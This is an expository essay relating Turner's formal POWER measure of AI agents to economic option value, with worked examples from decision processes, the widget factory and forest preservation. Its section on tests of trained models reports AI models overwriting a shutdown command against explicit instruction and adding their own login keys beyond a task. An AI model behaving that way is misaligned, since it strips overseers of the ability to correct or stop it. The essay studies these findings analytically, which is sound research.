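# Measuring an AI agent's power as the value of the options it holds open

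## The question and the concepts it uses

In ordinary speech, a powerful person is someone who can get many different things done. Money increases a person's power and imprisonment reduces it, because each changes how much the person can do, whatever they want. Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have tried to define this idea precisely. In *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*, Turner (2019) treats power as the ability to achieve goals in general and measures it, roughly, as the best an agent could do from its current situation, averaged over a range of goals it might have.

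Economists have a theory of something that looks similar, the option, which is a right, without an obligation, to take some action later. An option is valuable because its holder can see how things turn out and then act only if acting is worthwhile. An agent that could still achieve many goals seems to hold many options. Is its power simply the value of those options?

Writers on AI risk often talk as if keeping options open were a form of power. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes power-seeking as a tendency to preserve options and acquire resources whatever the goal, and cites a game of hide-and-seek between AI agents as an early case. The agents earned points only for hiding or for finding each other, yet the hiders learned to lock movable blocks into barriers, and the seekers learned to get over them with ramps. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) lists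 survival, resources, information and keeping one's options open as useful things that mostly count as power.

The worry behind this work is that an agent with a slightly wrong goal has reason to stay switched on and gather resources, since almost any goal is easier to reach that way. Turner expects that agents which act optimally and care about the long run would generally stop their designers from deactivating them, if they physically could. One possible remedy is to subtract a penalty from the agent's reward when it gains or holds too much power. The penalty has to be a number in the same units as the reward, large enough to deter the agent but small enough that it still does something useful. Option theory supplies numbers of about the right kind, along with results on how they change when the future grows more uncertain or when a step can't be undone. If power is option value, those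 results should also apply to the penalty. If the resemblance is only partial, a designer who relies on them could heavily penalize freedom that is worth nothing to the agent and allow a step that seriously harms the people overseeing it.

Researchers also disagree about how to measure power. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), which concerns people losing power to a system that advises them, rules out any measure that depends on a distribution over goals, because the person has one particular set of preferences, not a random one. It also requires a measure to track the person's ability to change outcomes, not their luck in having good outcomes within reach. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) combines a person's abilities across many goals, but its axioms exclude a plain average because they count one goal the person can certainly achieve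 for more than two goals they can each achieve with probability one half. Tarsney proves that no notion of power that is useful for most goals can rank every pair of options an agent might face.

Power could be valuable to an AI system without the system seeking it. Thorstad (2026) argues this point in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Money would help with many of his goals, he writes, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He finds that the existing theorems do not show that agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree. The value of power is a narrower question, and it can be studied without settling whether AI systems would pursue power.

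### Decision processes

The standard model of an agent that acts over time is the Markov decision process. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which a system learns from numerical rewards), illustrates it with a robot that collects empty cans in an office. A *state* is the situation at one moment, which in this example is whether the robot's battery is high or low. An *action* is something the agent can do in that state, such as searching for cans, waiting for someone to bring one, or going back to recharge. For each state and action, the model gives the probabilities of what comes next. For example, a search that starts on a low battery may drain it completely. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. This is mostly a requirement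 on how the state is described, since the state has to include anything from the past that still affects what comes next.

A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state. A *reward function* assigns numbers to what happens and represents the agent's goal. The robot gets 1 for each can and loses 3 whenever its battery dies and someone has to rescue it. A different reward function would give the robot a different goal in the same office, with the same battery. Because the goal is defined separately from the world, we can ask how well an agent in a given state could do for goals other than its own.

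The *discount rate*, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, says how much later rewards count. A reward t steps away counts γ to the power t as much as one received now, so at γ = 1/2 a reward on the next step counts half, and an agent with γ near 1 is very patient. (In finance the term runs the other way. A discount rate of 10 percent a year corresponds to a γ of 1/1.1, or about 0.91, and a higher rate means less patience.)

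With these pieces in place, the *attainable value* of a state, for one given goal, is the highest expected discounted reward that any policy can get from there:

$$V^*_R(s) = \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t)\right]$$

Here R is the reward function, π ranges over policies, and the agent starts in state s and passes through the states $s_0, s_1, s_2$ and so on. Textbooks call this the optimal value. It is what an agent could get by acting perfectly, which may be much more than a real agent gets.

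Turner has since criticized one use of this framework. In May 2023 he added a note to his own post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, saying that its narrow technical claims are correct but that it is "practically irrelevant to alignment" because it gives an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning. He came to think it is a mistake to treat the reward used in training as the goal the trained system will have. This objection counts against predictions about trained systems. It matters less for the question of what power is worth, because there a reward function only needs to describe what somebody wants.

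### Options

The SEC's *An Introduction to Options*, a bulletin from the American securities regulator, gives a typical example. An investor pays $2.20 a share for an option, the right to buy a stock at $70 until a set date in December, while the stock trades at $68. Using that right is called *exercising* the option. Exercising it today would mean paying $70 for a $68 stock, so the option has no immediate exercise value. The whole $2.20 pays for the chance that the stock will rise above $70 before the date.

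Two weeks later, the stock is worth $80 and the option $10.20. The holder could gain $10 by exercising the option now, and the other 20 cents reflect what the stock might still do before the option expires. Traders call the $10 the option's intrinsic value and the 20 cents its time value, terms that the Options Industry Council explains in *Leverage & Risk*. The holder can lose this value by waiting. In the SEC's example, the holder waits, the stock falls to $65, and the option expires worthless.

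The ability to delay an investment is an option, even without a contract. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, considers a firm that can build a widget factory for $800 and can never get the money back. The factory makes one widget a year, starting at once. A widget sells for $100 today, and next year the price will move to either $150 or $50, with equal chances, and stay there. The average price is therefore $100 every year. At 10 percent interest, $100 a year forever, starting now, is worth $1,100, so building today gains $300 on average. Alternatively, the firm can wait a year and build only if the price has risen. Half the time, it then gets a factory worth $1,650 for $800, a gain of $850. Otherwise, it builds nothing and loses nothing. The average gain is $425 a year from now, or $386 in today's money, which is $86 more than the gain from building today.

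The freedom to decide next year is worth that $86, compared with having to build now or never. Investing "kills" the option, as Pindyck puts it, and the firm should count that loss as a cost of building. The gain arises because the firm learns something during the year and could not have undone the investment. The amount would change if either condition were missing, which is one reason economists have more than one measure of an option's value, as Traeger explains in *What's the Option?* (2013).

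### An agent at a junction

We can compare the two ideas in a very small decision process. An agent stands at a junction. If it goes left, it enters room A and stays there for good. If it goes right, it enters a hall with doors to rooms B and C, picks one room, and stays there for good. It cannot return from the hall to the junction.

Each room gives the agent a fixed reward between 0 and 1 on every step it spends there, and the hall gives none. A goal is therefore a list of three numbers, one for each room. In the goal distribution, meaning the probabilities of the different goals the agent might have, the three numbers are independent and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Finally, γ is so close to 1 that the one step without reward in the hall makes almost no difference.

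Going left is worth 1/2 per step on average, the mean of a single number between 0 and 1. This average doesn't depend on any choice, so an agent shut in room A from the start would have the same one.

Going right is worth more, because an agent in the hall can take the better of two rooms. The chance that B and C both pay less than x is x², so the larger of the two rewards has density 2x, and its mean is

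$$\int_0^1 x\cdot 2x\,dx = \frac{2}{3}.$$

Turning right is therefore better than turning left by an average of 1/6 per step, though not for every goal. Each of the three rooms is equally likely to be the best one, and two of them lie to the right, so turning right is better for two thirds of goals.

Both results are 2/3, but one is an average reward and the other is a share of goals. They agree only because the rewards are uniform. If high rewards were more common than low ones, so that the chance that a room's reward is less than x was x² instead of x, the average reward would be 2/3 for turning left and 4/5 for turning right. Right would still be the better turn for exactly two thirds of goals.

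Which way is better also depends on how patient the agent is. Going through the hall delays the reward by one step, so the average for turning right is 2/3 times γ. At γ = 3/4 that average is 1/2, the same as for room A, and a less patient agent, with a smaller γ, does better on average by going left.

The layout resembles one in *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, where an agent can take candy at once or wait and then choose between a chocolate bar and a hug. Waiting is also optimal for two thirds of goals there when the future matters a lot. The main difference is that the paper's waiting state has a random reward of its own, which this example omits to simplify the arithmetic.

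An agent in the hall holds two options, a right to enter B and a right to enter C. Entering B exercises one and ends the other. Unlike the stock option, these have no $70 exercise price and no December expiry date, although each extra step in the hall forgoes a step's reward. A bigger difference concerns learning. Pindyck's firm waits because next year it will know the price. Whether anyone knows more once the agent has reached the hall depends on who is valuing the options.

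### Who might value the hall

The agent itself is the obvious candidate. It knows its goal, so it has all three numbers before it takes a step, say 0.3 for A, 0.9 for B and 0.5 for C. Tarsney models agents of this sort, which rank the branches open to them by the best prospect each contains, given their goals, and take the highest-ranked branch.

An observer, such as a safety researcher or a regulator, is worse informed and can see the layout of the rooms but not the numbers. The agent's goal is already settled, but the observer does not know it, may never learn it, and opens no doors. The goal distribution therefore describes the observer's ignorance. According to Tarsney, complete ignorance requires that swapping the values of two outcomes leaves the probabilities unchanged and that no assignment of values is ruled out in advance. Three independent uniform numbers meet both conditions.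 An observer with evidence about how the agent was built would use a different distribution and get different averages.

The principal is the person or group for whom the agent acts, and who may correct it. One example is a company that puts an agent to work and finds a month later that it asked for the wrong thing. The principal may change the goal after the agent has left the junction, so the numbers that apply when the agent is in the hall can differ from those it started with. The new numbers do not exist yet when the agent is at the junction, so the principal can be uncertain about them and the agent cannot look them up. The principal also has to rely on the agent to accept the change. The designers Turner describes are in this position. They control the agent at first, and they count on being able to switch it off if it misbehaves.

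## Power as average attainable value

In one of several philosophical definitions, the dispositional view, power is the ability to achieve a range of goals, which a person can have without ever using it. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; published 2021) expresses this ability as a number that can be calculated for a Markov decision process. The paper writes the number as POWER to distinguish it from the everyday word.

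### From attainable value to POWER

The attainable value of a state measures how well an agent starting there could do at one goal. Turner and colleagues average this value over a distribution of goals to cover a range of them. The average uses the best policy for each goal, so it assumes the agent is given its goal before it acts. The definition of POWER corrects two faults in this plain average.

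The average includes the reward for the state the agent is already in. The agent collects that reward whatever it does next, so it reflects luck and not ability. Suppose most goals in the distribution pay well for standing in the doorway of a cell that is about to lock. The plain average would rate the doorway highly, although an agent there can only go in. Subtracting the current state's reward fixes this. (If every state has the same average reward, as in the examples below, the subtraction takes the same amount from each state and leaves their order alone.)

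The average also grows without limit as the agent becomes more patient. A state that the agent can never leave, with an average reward of 1/2 per step, has an average attainable value of 5 at γ = 0.9, 50 at γ = 0.99 and 500 at γ = 0.999. It would be odd if a trapped agent became a hundred times more powerful by caring more about the future. Once the current reward is gone, the remaining rewards have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ). Dividing by that sum turns the total into a weighted average reward per step:

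$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\left[V^*_R(s)-R(s)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal D$ is the goal distribution and the other symbols mean the same as before. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, so does POWER.

An action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with at least as much POWER. This definition compares the two actions with each other, not with the agent's current POWER. At the junction from the previous section, a very patient agent has POWER of 3/4, because it can still reach the best of three rooms. Its POWER falls to 2/3 if it turns right into the hall and to 1/2 if it turns left into room A. Turning right therefore seeks more POWER than turning left, even though both reduce it.

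### The paper's worked example

Turner and colleagues illustrate the measure with a small world in which an agent can shut down, enter a room on the left or enter a room on the right. It can't undo any of these moves. Each room has a lower and an upper position. In the right room, the agent can stay in either position indefinitely. In the left room, it can stay in the lower position, but it must go back down from the upper one after one step. The reward for each state is an independent random number, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

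After shutdown, the agent has no choices and gets the same reward on every step. That reward averages 1/2 across reward functions, so POWER is 1/2 at any discount rate.

In the lower position on the right, the agent can pick the better of two positions and stay there, much like the agent in the hall. POWER is therefore 2/3, again at any discount rate.

The lower position on the left is more interesting. On the next step, the agent can have the better of the two rewards, worth 2/3 on average. On the step after that, it will be in the lower position whichever it preferred, because it either stayed there or had to come back. That step is worth 1/2 on average. The pattern then repeats, and the second step in each pair counts γ times as much as the first, so POWER is

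$$\frac{\tfrac{2}{3}+\tfrac{1}{2}\gamma}{1+\gamma}.$$

| State | What the agent can do next | POWER at γ = 0.5 | POWER at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Left room, lower position | Stay, or visit the upper position every other step | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Right room, lower position | Stay, or move up and stay there | 0.67 | 0.67 |

A very impatient agent has almost as much POWER on the left as on the right because it cares only about the next step, which offers the same choice in both rooms. A more patient agent has less POWER on the left because it also cares about the forced returns.

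In this example, any average above 1/2 comes from choosing a route to suit the goal. An agent that had to use the same route for every goal would average 1/2 in all three states.

### How large POWER can be, and how fast it can change

No state's POWER can exceed the average of the highest reward in the world. A state reaches this limit if the agent can move from it to any state in one step and then stay there. With n states and the uniform rewards used above, the limit is n/(n + 1), which is 2/3 for two states, 3/4 for three, and 10/11 for ten. The tenth state adds less than 0.01, so with these rewards POWER differs little between a large set of options and a very large one.

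Turner and colleagues also prove that POWER changes little between neighbouring states if the agent is patient and can move freely between them. If all rewards lie between b and c, and the agent can get from either state to the other in one step with certainty, the POWER of the two states differs by at most (c − b)(1 − γ). This is because an agent in the worse state can move to the better one and lose only one step. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the difference is at most 0.1. The two positions in the left-hand room differ by about 0.009.

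A patient agent therefore can't lose much POWER by taking a step it can immediately undo. The right-hand room and shutdown differ in POWER by 1/6 however patient the agent is, because it can't return from shutdown. But an irreversible step can also leave POWER unchanged. For example, an agent that must choose permanently between two identical rooms has the same POWER in either.

All these values assume that the agent acts optimally. Turner and colleagues point out that this can be strange, since some policy would have you choose the winning lottery ticket, but nobody would conclude that you have the power to win the lottery. They suggest replacing the optimal policy with the best one the agent knows. In their example, a left branch leads easily to two end states. A right branch leads to three, but two of those each require one particular action out of an astronomically large number. With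 uniform rewards, POWER is 2/3 on the left and 3/4 on the right. An agent that hasn't found the two rare actions can reach only one end state on the right, so that branch is worth 1/2 to it, less than the left branch. To measure a real system's power, we would need to know which options it can find as well as which options exist.

### The choice of goals

POWER also depends on the goal distribution, and a different distribution can reverse the order of two states. In an extreme case, all the probability is on a single goal, which assigns a reward of 1 to being shut down and 0 to everything else. Shutdown then has a POWER of 1, the maximum, and both rooms have 0, so a permanently shut-down agent would count as maximally powerful.

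A less extreme distribution can give the same result. Suppose an observer assigns probability p to the agent wanting only to be shut down, and otherwise uses the uniform rewards. Shutdown then has POWER of p + (1 − p)/2, and the right-hand room has 2(1 − p)/3, so shutdown has more POWER whenever p is greater than 1/7. Someone must therefore choose a distribution over goals before POWER can rank any two states.

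### Why larger sets of options usually win

Turner and colleagues say that shutdown has less POWER than the right-hand room in the sense that fewer ways of assigning the rewards favour shutdown.

The first step is to define what it means to have more options. An option in this theory is a record of how much discounted time the agent would spend in each state if it followed a given policy. From the lower position on the left, the agent can either stay or alternate between the two left-hand positions. If we swap the names of the left-hand positions with those of the right-hand ones, each of these options becomes one that is available on the right. The set of options on the right therefore contains a copy of the set on the left, plus an extra option, which is to move up and stay.

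Swapping the rewards of the two rooms in the same way turns any goal that favours the left into one that favours the right. After the swap, the agent on the right can copy the left's old best plan and earn what that plan earned, while the agent on the left can get no more than the right used to offer. Each goal that favours the left has a different partner that favours the right, so among all the ways of shuffling the rewards, those that favour the left can't outnumber those that favour the right.

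The same argument applies to a whole goal distribution. However lopsided the distribution is, the larger set has more POWER under at least as many shuffled versions of the distribution as the smaller set does. A similar theorem covers actions. If two actions lead to separate regions, and the options in one region include a copy of those in the other, then the action leading to the larger region is optimal at least as often across the shuffles.

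Exact copies are hard to find, because even a delay can rule one out. In the earlier junction example, rooms B and C are one step further away than room A, so the options on the right don't contain a copy of the option on the left. Turner and colleagues have another theorem for the limit of extreme patience, where such delays stop mattering and only the agent's long-run behaviour counts. In that limit, agents tend to end up in the larger set of lasting positions. Shutdown is a single lasting position, so if there are several others, avoiding shutdown is best under most shuffles.

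A step that leads to more POWER can still be suboptimal for most goals. In one of the paper's examples, one first step leads to a state with POWER of 3/4, and the alternative leads to a state with POWER of 2/3. The step to the higher-POWER state is optimal for only a third of goals. It keeps one more final outcome open, but for the other two thirds of goals it only delays the best outcome. POWER is an average of values, so it doesn't measure the share of goals for which moving to a state is optimal.

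### Agents that don't act optimally

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that agents act optimally. It requires only that an agent be *retargetable*, meaning that changing some setting, such as its reward function, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. One example is a simplified game of Pac-Man in which the player ends up dead, with a cherry or with an apple. Of the six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes, two make death the best outcome and four make one of the fruits best. In general, if each setting that leads to one set of outcomes can be turned into n different settings that lead to another, then at least n times as many settings lead to the second set as to the first. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022), a dissertation that also proposes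 a penalty on changes in what an agent can attain, concludes that a larger share of settings lead to power-seeking when more power is at stake.

A player who picks one of the three outcomes at random also meets the condition, and ends up with fruit two thirds of the time. "Seeking power" in these theorems therefore doesn't require any interest in power, or even a goal. A player who always chooses death doesn't meet the condition.

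How much a change in reward can redirect an agent also depends on how well its learning algorithm explores. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards are rare, the learning algorithm DQN explored too poorly to get out of the first room, so rewards placed elsewhere could not lead it to leave. Algorithms that explore better can learn to go where the reward is. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that training methods will become more retargetable as they become more useful, and will therefore tend to produce agents that seek power.

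### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that we can learn little from these theorems about what real systems will do. He objects mainly to the shuffling, an objection he develops further in his 2026 paper.

Thorstad imagines an agent in the two-room world that values shutdown at 3, each position on the left at 2 and each position on the right at 1, so it will shut down. Most ways of shuffling these values would make it avoid shutdown, but the agent acts on the values it has. The shuffles matter only if it could easily have ended up with one of them. He compares this to meeting an old lady whom he could help across the street, rob, blackmail or murder. If we shuffled his values over these four acts, a crime would rank highest three quarters of the time. That is no reason to expect him to commit a crime, because people don't get their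 values at random.

In his second example, Dreamland, designers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. The counting argument now implies that most agents will go to Dreamland. If that is right, the danger has an easy solution. If agents would not go there, presumably because a sophisticated agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much the same, then the number of states is also a poor guide to what agents would do about shutdown.

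Dreamland is the more troubling example for measuring power because it affects POWER as well as the predictions. If ten states with independent uniform rewards replace shutdown, and the agent can move freely between them, its POWER there rises from 1/2 to 10/11, well above that of the right-hand room. If the ten states always share the same reward, POWER stays at 1/2. The result therefore depends on the modeller's judgement about which outcomes an agent might value differently.

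Thorstad also sees a gap between avoiding shutdown and taking power from humanity. An agent that seeks POWER only puts itself in a better position to achieve its goals, which might include saving the whales. Turner and colleagues concede some of this. They only conjecture that patient agents would gather resources at other agents' expense, and they accept that designers try to choose good reward functions, but they reply that such functions may be hard to specify.

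Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, give a fuller reply by including training in the theory. They count only the goals for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal, and there can be several. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so an agent whose goal was to get the coin would have behaved the same as one whose goal was to reach the end. When the coin was moved elsewhere, the trained agent ignored it and ran to the end.

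Krakovna and Kramar then consider a trained agent in an unfamiliar situation where it can shut down. Training provided no rewards for states the agent never visited, so shuffling those states' rewards produces goals equally consistent with training. If a sufficiently patient agent can reach n other states and keep returning to them, avoiding shutdown is best for at least n/(n + 1) of these goals, or 90 percent when n is nine.

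This result answers the complaint that the theorems ignore training, but it relies on two strong assumptions: that training picks at random among the goals that fit it, and that the agent cannot return from the new situation to any state it saw in training. Krakovna and Kramar list both as simplifications they would like to relax. Thorstad's argument gives reason to doubt the first. He expects a system that has learned from text about nearly every area of human life to misjudge new situations much less often than an agent that has only played one simple game. If so, the goals that fit its training are far from equally likely.

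Tarsney agrees that the earlier theorems assume too much about goals, in particular that an agent maximizes a discounted sum of separate rewards, and he builds a more general account. He argues that this account is more likely to predict what agents do if they will have chances to gain absolute or nearly absolute power. If so, small experiments would be a poor test, because they rarely offer such chances.

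The dispute over which goals real agents will have doesn't affect how POWER is calculated from a set of states and a goal distribution. But choosing the distribution requires the same judgement about which goals are likely, and a careless choice will produce a misleading value.

### Tests on trained models

Experimenters usually look for particular behaviours, often refusal to shut down, instead of trying to calculate POWER. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes an experiment in which testers gave AI models a series of maths problems and asked them to shut themselves down partway through. The models sometimes overwrote the shutdown command, even when the testers had explicitly told them not to.

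Power-seeking appears to be uncommon in routine work. Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, had seven leading models administer an isolated Linux computer, over 2,800 tasks in all. They looked for steps that went beyond what the job needed, such as a model adding its own login key while setting up remote access. After correcting for mistakes by the AI judges that read the logs, they estimated that models sought power in 0 to about 5 percent of cases, depending on the model. The judges caught every case when the researchers explicitly prompted models to seek power, so missed cases probably don't explain the low rates. A rate near 5 percent would still matter for an agent that carries out thousands of tasks.

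Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, followed one small model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its training. At each stage they gave it the same 76 prompts and measured how often its answers contained reasoning about behaviour such as evading shutdown or hiding what it was doing. The rate was 25 percent after the model was trained on example answers, and 38 percent after it was trained further on people's preferences between pairs of answers. It peaked at 46 percent early in reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, then fell to 12 percent by the end.

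Counting possible goals gives no reason to expect this rise and fall, which fits better with Thorstad's view that the details of training matter. But the study measured only what one model wrote, not its actions. The height of the peak is also less certain than the fall, because the two AI judges agreed on only 55 percent of the answers at the peak, compared with 88 percent of the final model's answers.

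## Real option value and quasi-option value in economics

The definition of POWER assumes that the agent knows its goal before it acts. Economists who value an option also have to decide what the chooser will know and when, and what to compare the option with. They have made these choices in at least three ways, and "option value" can mean any of the resulting values.

### Three meanings of option value

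Option value, the oldest of the economic concepts covered here, comes from Weisbrod (1964), in *Collective-Consumption Services of Individual-Consumption Goods*. One of his examples, which Reiling and Anderson (1980) retell in *The Relevance of Option Value in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, is a private park like Sequoia National Park. Suppose the owner charges each visitor the most that visitor would pay and still can't cover the park's costs. Closing the park then looks efficient. But other people might want to visit one day, and they would pay something now to keep that possibility, even if they never go. The owner has no way to charge them, so the park may close even though it is worth keeping.

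Later economists defined option value more narrowly, as the most a person would pay for guaranteed access to something minus the average benefit they can expect from it. Suppose a person has an even chance of needing a bus next month, in which case the ride would be worth $3 more to them than the fare. The average benefit is $1.50. If a dollar matters equally to them whether or not they need the bus, they would accept a fee of up to $1.50, payable either way, to make sure it runs, so the option value is zero. If a dollar matters twice as much when they need the bus, perhaps because they only need it when out of work, they would accept a fee of up to $2, and the option value is 50 cents. If a dollar matters half as much when they need the bus, they would accept a fee of only $1, and the option value is minus 50 cents.

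This kind of option value comes from attitudes to risk. Reiling and Anderson credit Richard Schmalensee with showing in 1972 that it can be positive or negative. It does not depend on learning, since the person in the example never uses new information to make a better decision.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a planner who must decide whether to develop wild land without knowing what the land is worth. Once developed, the land cannot be restored. They showed that a planner who will know more later has an extra reason to preserve the land now, even if the planner is indifferent to risk. They called this extra value *quasi-option value* to distinguish it from Weisbrod's option value. Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year, and Michael Hanemann later put the argument in the form most economists now use.

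The third meaning comes from finance. Stewart Myers coined the term "real option" in 1977 for an opportunity to invest in something like a factory, as opposed to an option on a stock. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck popularized the approach in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. Their measure, *real option value*, is the value of being able to build now or later minus the value of having to build now or never, which came to $86 for the widget factory.

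### Traeger's two-period model

Traeger compares quasi-option value with real option value in a two-period model. In the first period, a decision-maker either preserves something, such as a forest, or irreversibly alters it. They then learn more, such as how valuable the forest is. If they preserved the forest, they choose again in the second period.

Let 0 stand for preserving and 1 for altering. The first-period payoff, $u_1$, depends on the first choice. The second-period payoff, $u_2$, depends on both choices and on the unknown fact, θ. Altering now is worth

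$$V(1)=u_1(1)+\mathbb{E}\left[u_2(1,1,\theta)\right].$$

Learning makes no difference to this value because no choice remains. It does make a difference to the value of preserving, for which Traeger considers three cases:

$$V^l(0)=u_1(0)+\mathbb{E}\left[\max\{u_2(0,0,\theta),\,u_2(0,1,\theta)\}\right]$$

$$V^p(0)=u_1(0)+\max\left\{\mathbb{E}[u_2(0,0,\theta)],\,\mathbb{E}[u_2(0,1,\theta)]\right\}$$

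$$V^n(0)=u_1(0)+\mathbb{E}\left[u_2(0,0,\theta)\right]$$

In the learning case (*l*), the decision-maker finds out θ and then takes whichever action is better. In the postponement case (*p*), the decision-maker can still alter the forest later but learns nothing in the meantime, so they take the action that is better on average. In the "now or never" case (*n*), the decision-maker cannot alter the forest later, so preserving it now means preserving it permanently.

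Quasi-option value is the gain from learning, provided that the decision-maker preserves the forest in the first period:

$$\text{QOV}=V^l(0)-V^p(0).$$

It can't be negative, because someone who knows θ can always do what they would have done without knowing it. The gain from merely having a second chance, with no new information, is what Traeger calls the *simple option value*:

$$\text{SOV}=V^p(0)-V^n(0).$$

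This can't be negative either, since nobody has to use the second chance.

The usual test in cost-benefit analysis is whether a project's net present value, or NPV, is positive. Here that means comparing altering the forest now with never altering it:

$$\text{NPV}=V(1)-V^n(0).$$

The test ignores the possibility of waiting. A decision-maker who does consider it should compare V(1) with $V^l(0)$, the value of preserving the forest and then choosing with better information. Quasi-option value and simple option value add up to $V^l(0)-V^n(0)$, so altering now is strictly better exactly when

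$$\text{NPV}>\text{QOV}+\text{SOV}.$$

A project is worth starting now only if its net present value is large enough to make up for losing the chance to learn more and the chance to go ahead later.

Real option value compares the best the decision-maker can do with learning and a second chance to the best they can do with neither:

$$\text{ROV}=\max\{V(1),V^l(0)\}-\max\{V(1),V^n(0)\}.$$

If this is positive, waiting is better. If it is zero, the ordinary test works, and the project should go ahead if its net present value is positive and be dropped if it is negative.

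### A worked example

Suppose that altering the forest yields 1 now and, in a second period, either a gain or a loss of 3 with equal chances. Preserving it yields nothing but leaves open the choice to alter it in the second period, which would bring the same gain or loss without the initial 1.

The later gain and loss cancel out on average, so altering the forest now is worth 1. Someone who waits and learns which one will occur will alter it only if it brings the gain of 3. That happens half the time, so waiting is worth 1.5. Without learning, altering later is worth 0 on average, the same as never altering.

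The second column of results shows what happens when the later gain or loss is only 1.

| | Later gain or loss of 3 | Later gain or loss of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Alter now, V(1) | 1 | 1 |
| Preserve, learn, then choose, $V^l(0)$ | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Preserve, then choose without learning, $V^p(0)$ | 0 | 0 |
| Preserve for good, $V^n(0)$ | 0 | 0 |
| Net present value | 1 | 1 |
| Quasi-option value | 1.5 | 0.5 |
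| Simple option value | 0 | 0 |
| Real option value | 0.5 | 0 |
| Better choice | Wait | Alter now |

The net present value is the same in both cases, so altering the forest passes the ordinary test both times. In the first case, altering it is a mistake, because waiting gives up a certain 1 for a 50% chance of avoiding a loss of 3, which is worth 1.5. In the second case, waiting gives up the same 1 for a 50% chance of avoiding a loss of only 1, which is worth 0.5, so altering the forest now is better.

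Quasi-option value is positive in both cases, so a positive value alone does not justify waiting. A. Myrick Freeman argued in 1984 that quasi-option value could be negative. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, replied that he had confused it with the net benefit of preserving, which is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 in the second case. They also pointed out that Arrow and Fisher had never claimed that irreversible actions are always wrong.

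Arrow and Fisher first presented quasi-option value as a kind of tax, so it loosely resembles a penalty on an AI agent's reward. A planner who ignores the chance to learn values altering the forest at 1 and preserving it at 0. Subtracting the quasi-option value from the value of altering the forest leaves −0.5 when the later gain or loss is 3, and 0.5 when it is 1. The planner then correctly preserves the forest in the first case and alters it in the second, without considering the chance to learn.

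A planner who already accounts for learning does not need this correction, and applying it would count the same benefit twice. Fisher and Hanemann agree with Freeman that quasi-option value is a result of a properly done analysis, not a separate benefit to add to it.

### When a delayed project is still worthwhile

The simple option value was zero in the example because going ahead later without learning was worth nothing on average. For the widget factory, it is $273. Building the factory today gains $300 on average, and waiting to see the price first gains $386. If the firm committed today to building next year, it would gain the same $300 a year later, or $273 in today's money, which is more than the zero it would gain by never building.

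The quasi-option value is the difference between $386 and $273, which is $114 when calculated from unrounded figures. A firm that compared only this $114 with the net present value of $300 would build at once. But the firm should wait, because adding the simple option value of $273 brings the total to $386, which exceeds the net present value. The real option value is the $86 difference between the two.

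The value lost by delaying a project depends on the discount rate. In one of Traeger's examples, a project costs 1 upfront and then turns out to be worth either 4 or nothing, with equal chances. Delaying it multiplies both the cost and the benefit by a discount factor β. Going ahead now has a net present value of 1. The simple option value is β and the quasi-option value is β/2, so waiting is better only if their sum, 3β/2, is more than 1, which means β must be more than 2/3. A less patient decision-maker should go ahead immediately, even though they would learn just as much by waiting.

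Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, tried the method on a partly hypothetical case, a mountainous area in Mexico that is home to a wild, perennial relative of corn. Breeders might be able to use the plant to create a perennial crop, but only if nobody had developed the land first. Under the paper's assumptions, the expected future benefit was about $3.1 billion from developing the land and $0.8 billion from preserving it. A planner who ignored learning would therefore develop the land immediately if doing so brought any extra benefit in the first period. The quasi-option value was $328 million, so a planner who allowed for learning would develop immediately only if the extra first-period benefit was larger than that. (The higher future benefit of development doesn't affect this comparison, because the planner could still get it by developing later. It appears in both the net present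 value and the simple option value, and so cancels out.)

### Are the two values the same?

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that quasi-option value and real option value are equivalent. He had a practical reason to want this result, since it would let environmental economists use the large body of theory that financial economists have about pricing options.

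His argument is intuitively appealing. The right to postpone a decision and what the decision-maker will learn in the meantime are each valuable only because of the other, so it seems natural that they should have the same value.

Fisher made an algebraic error. He took the larger of the values of acting now and waiting with learning, and subtracted the larger of the values of acting now and waiting without learning. He then cancelled the value of acting now from both terms, leaving the difference between the two kinds of waiting, which is quasi-option value. This works if waiting is the better choice both with and without learning, but fails when someone who expected to learn nothing would act now. In the forest example with a later gain or loss of 3, the correct difference is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, but cancelling gives 1.5 − 0 = 1.5.

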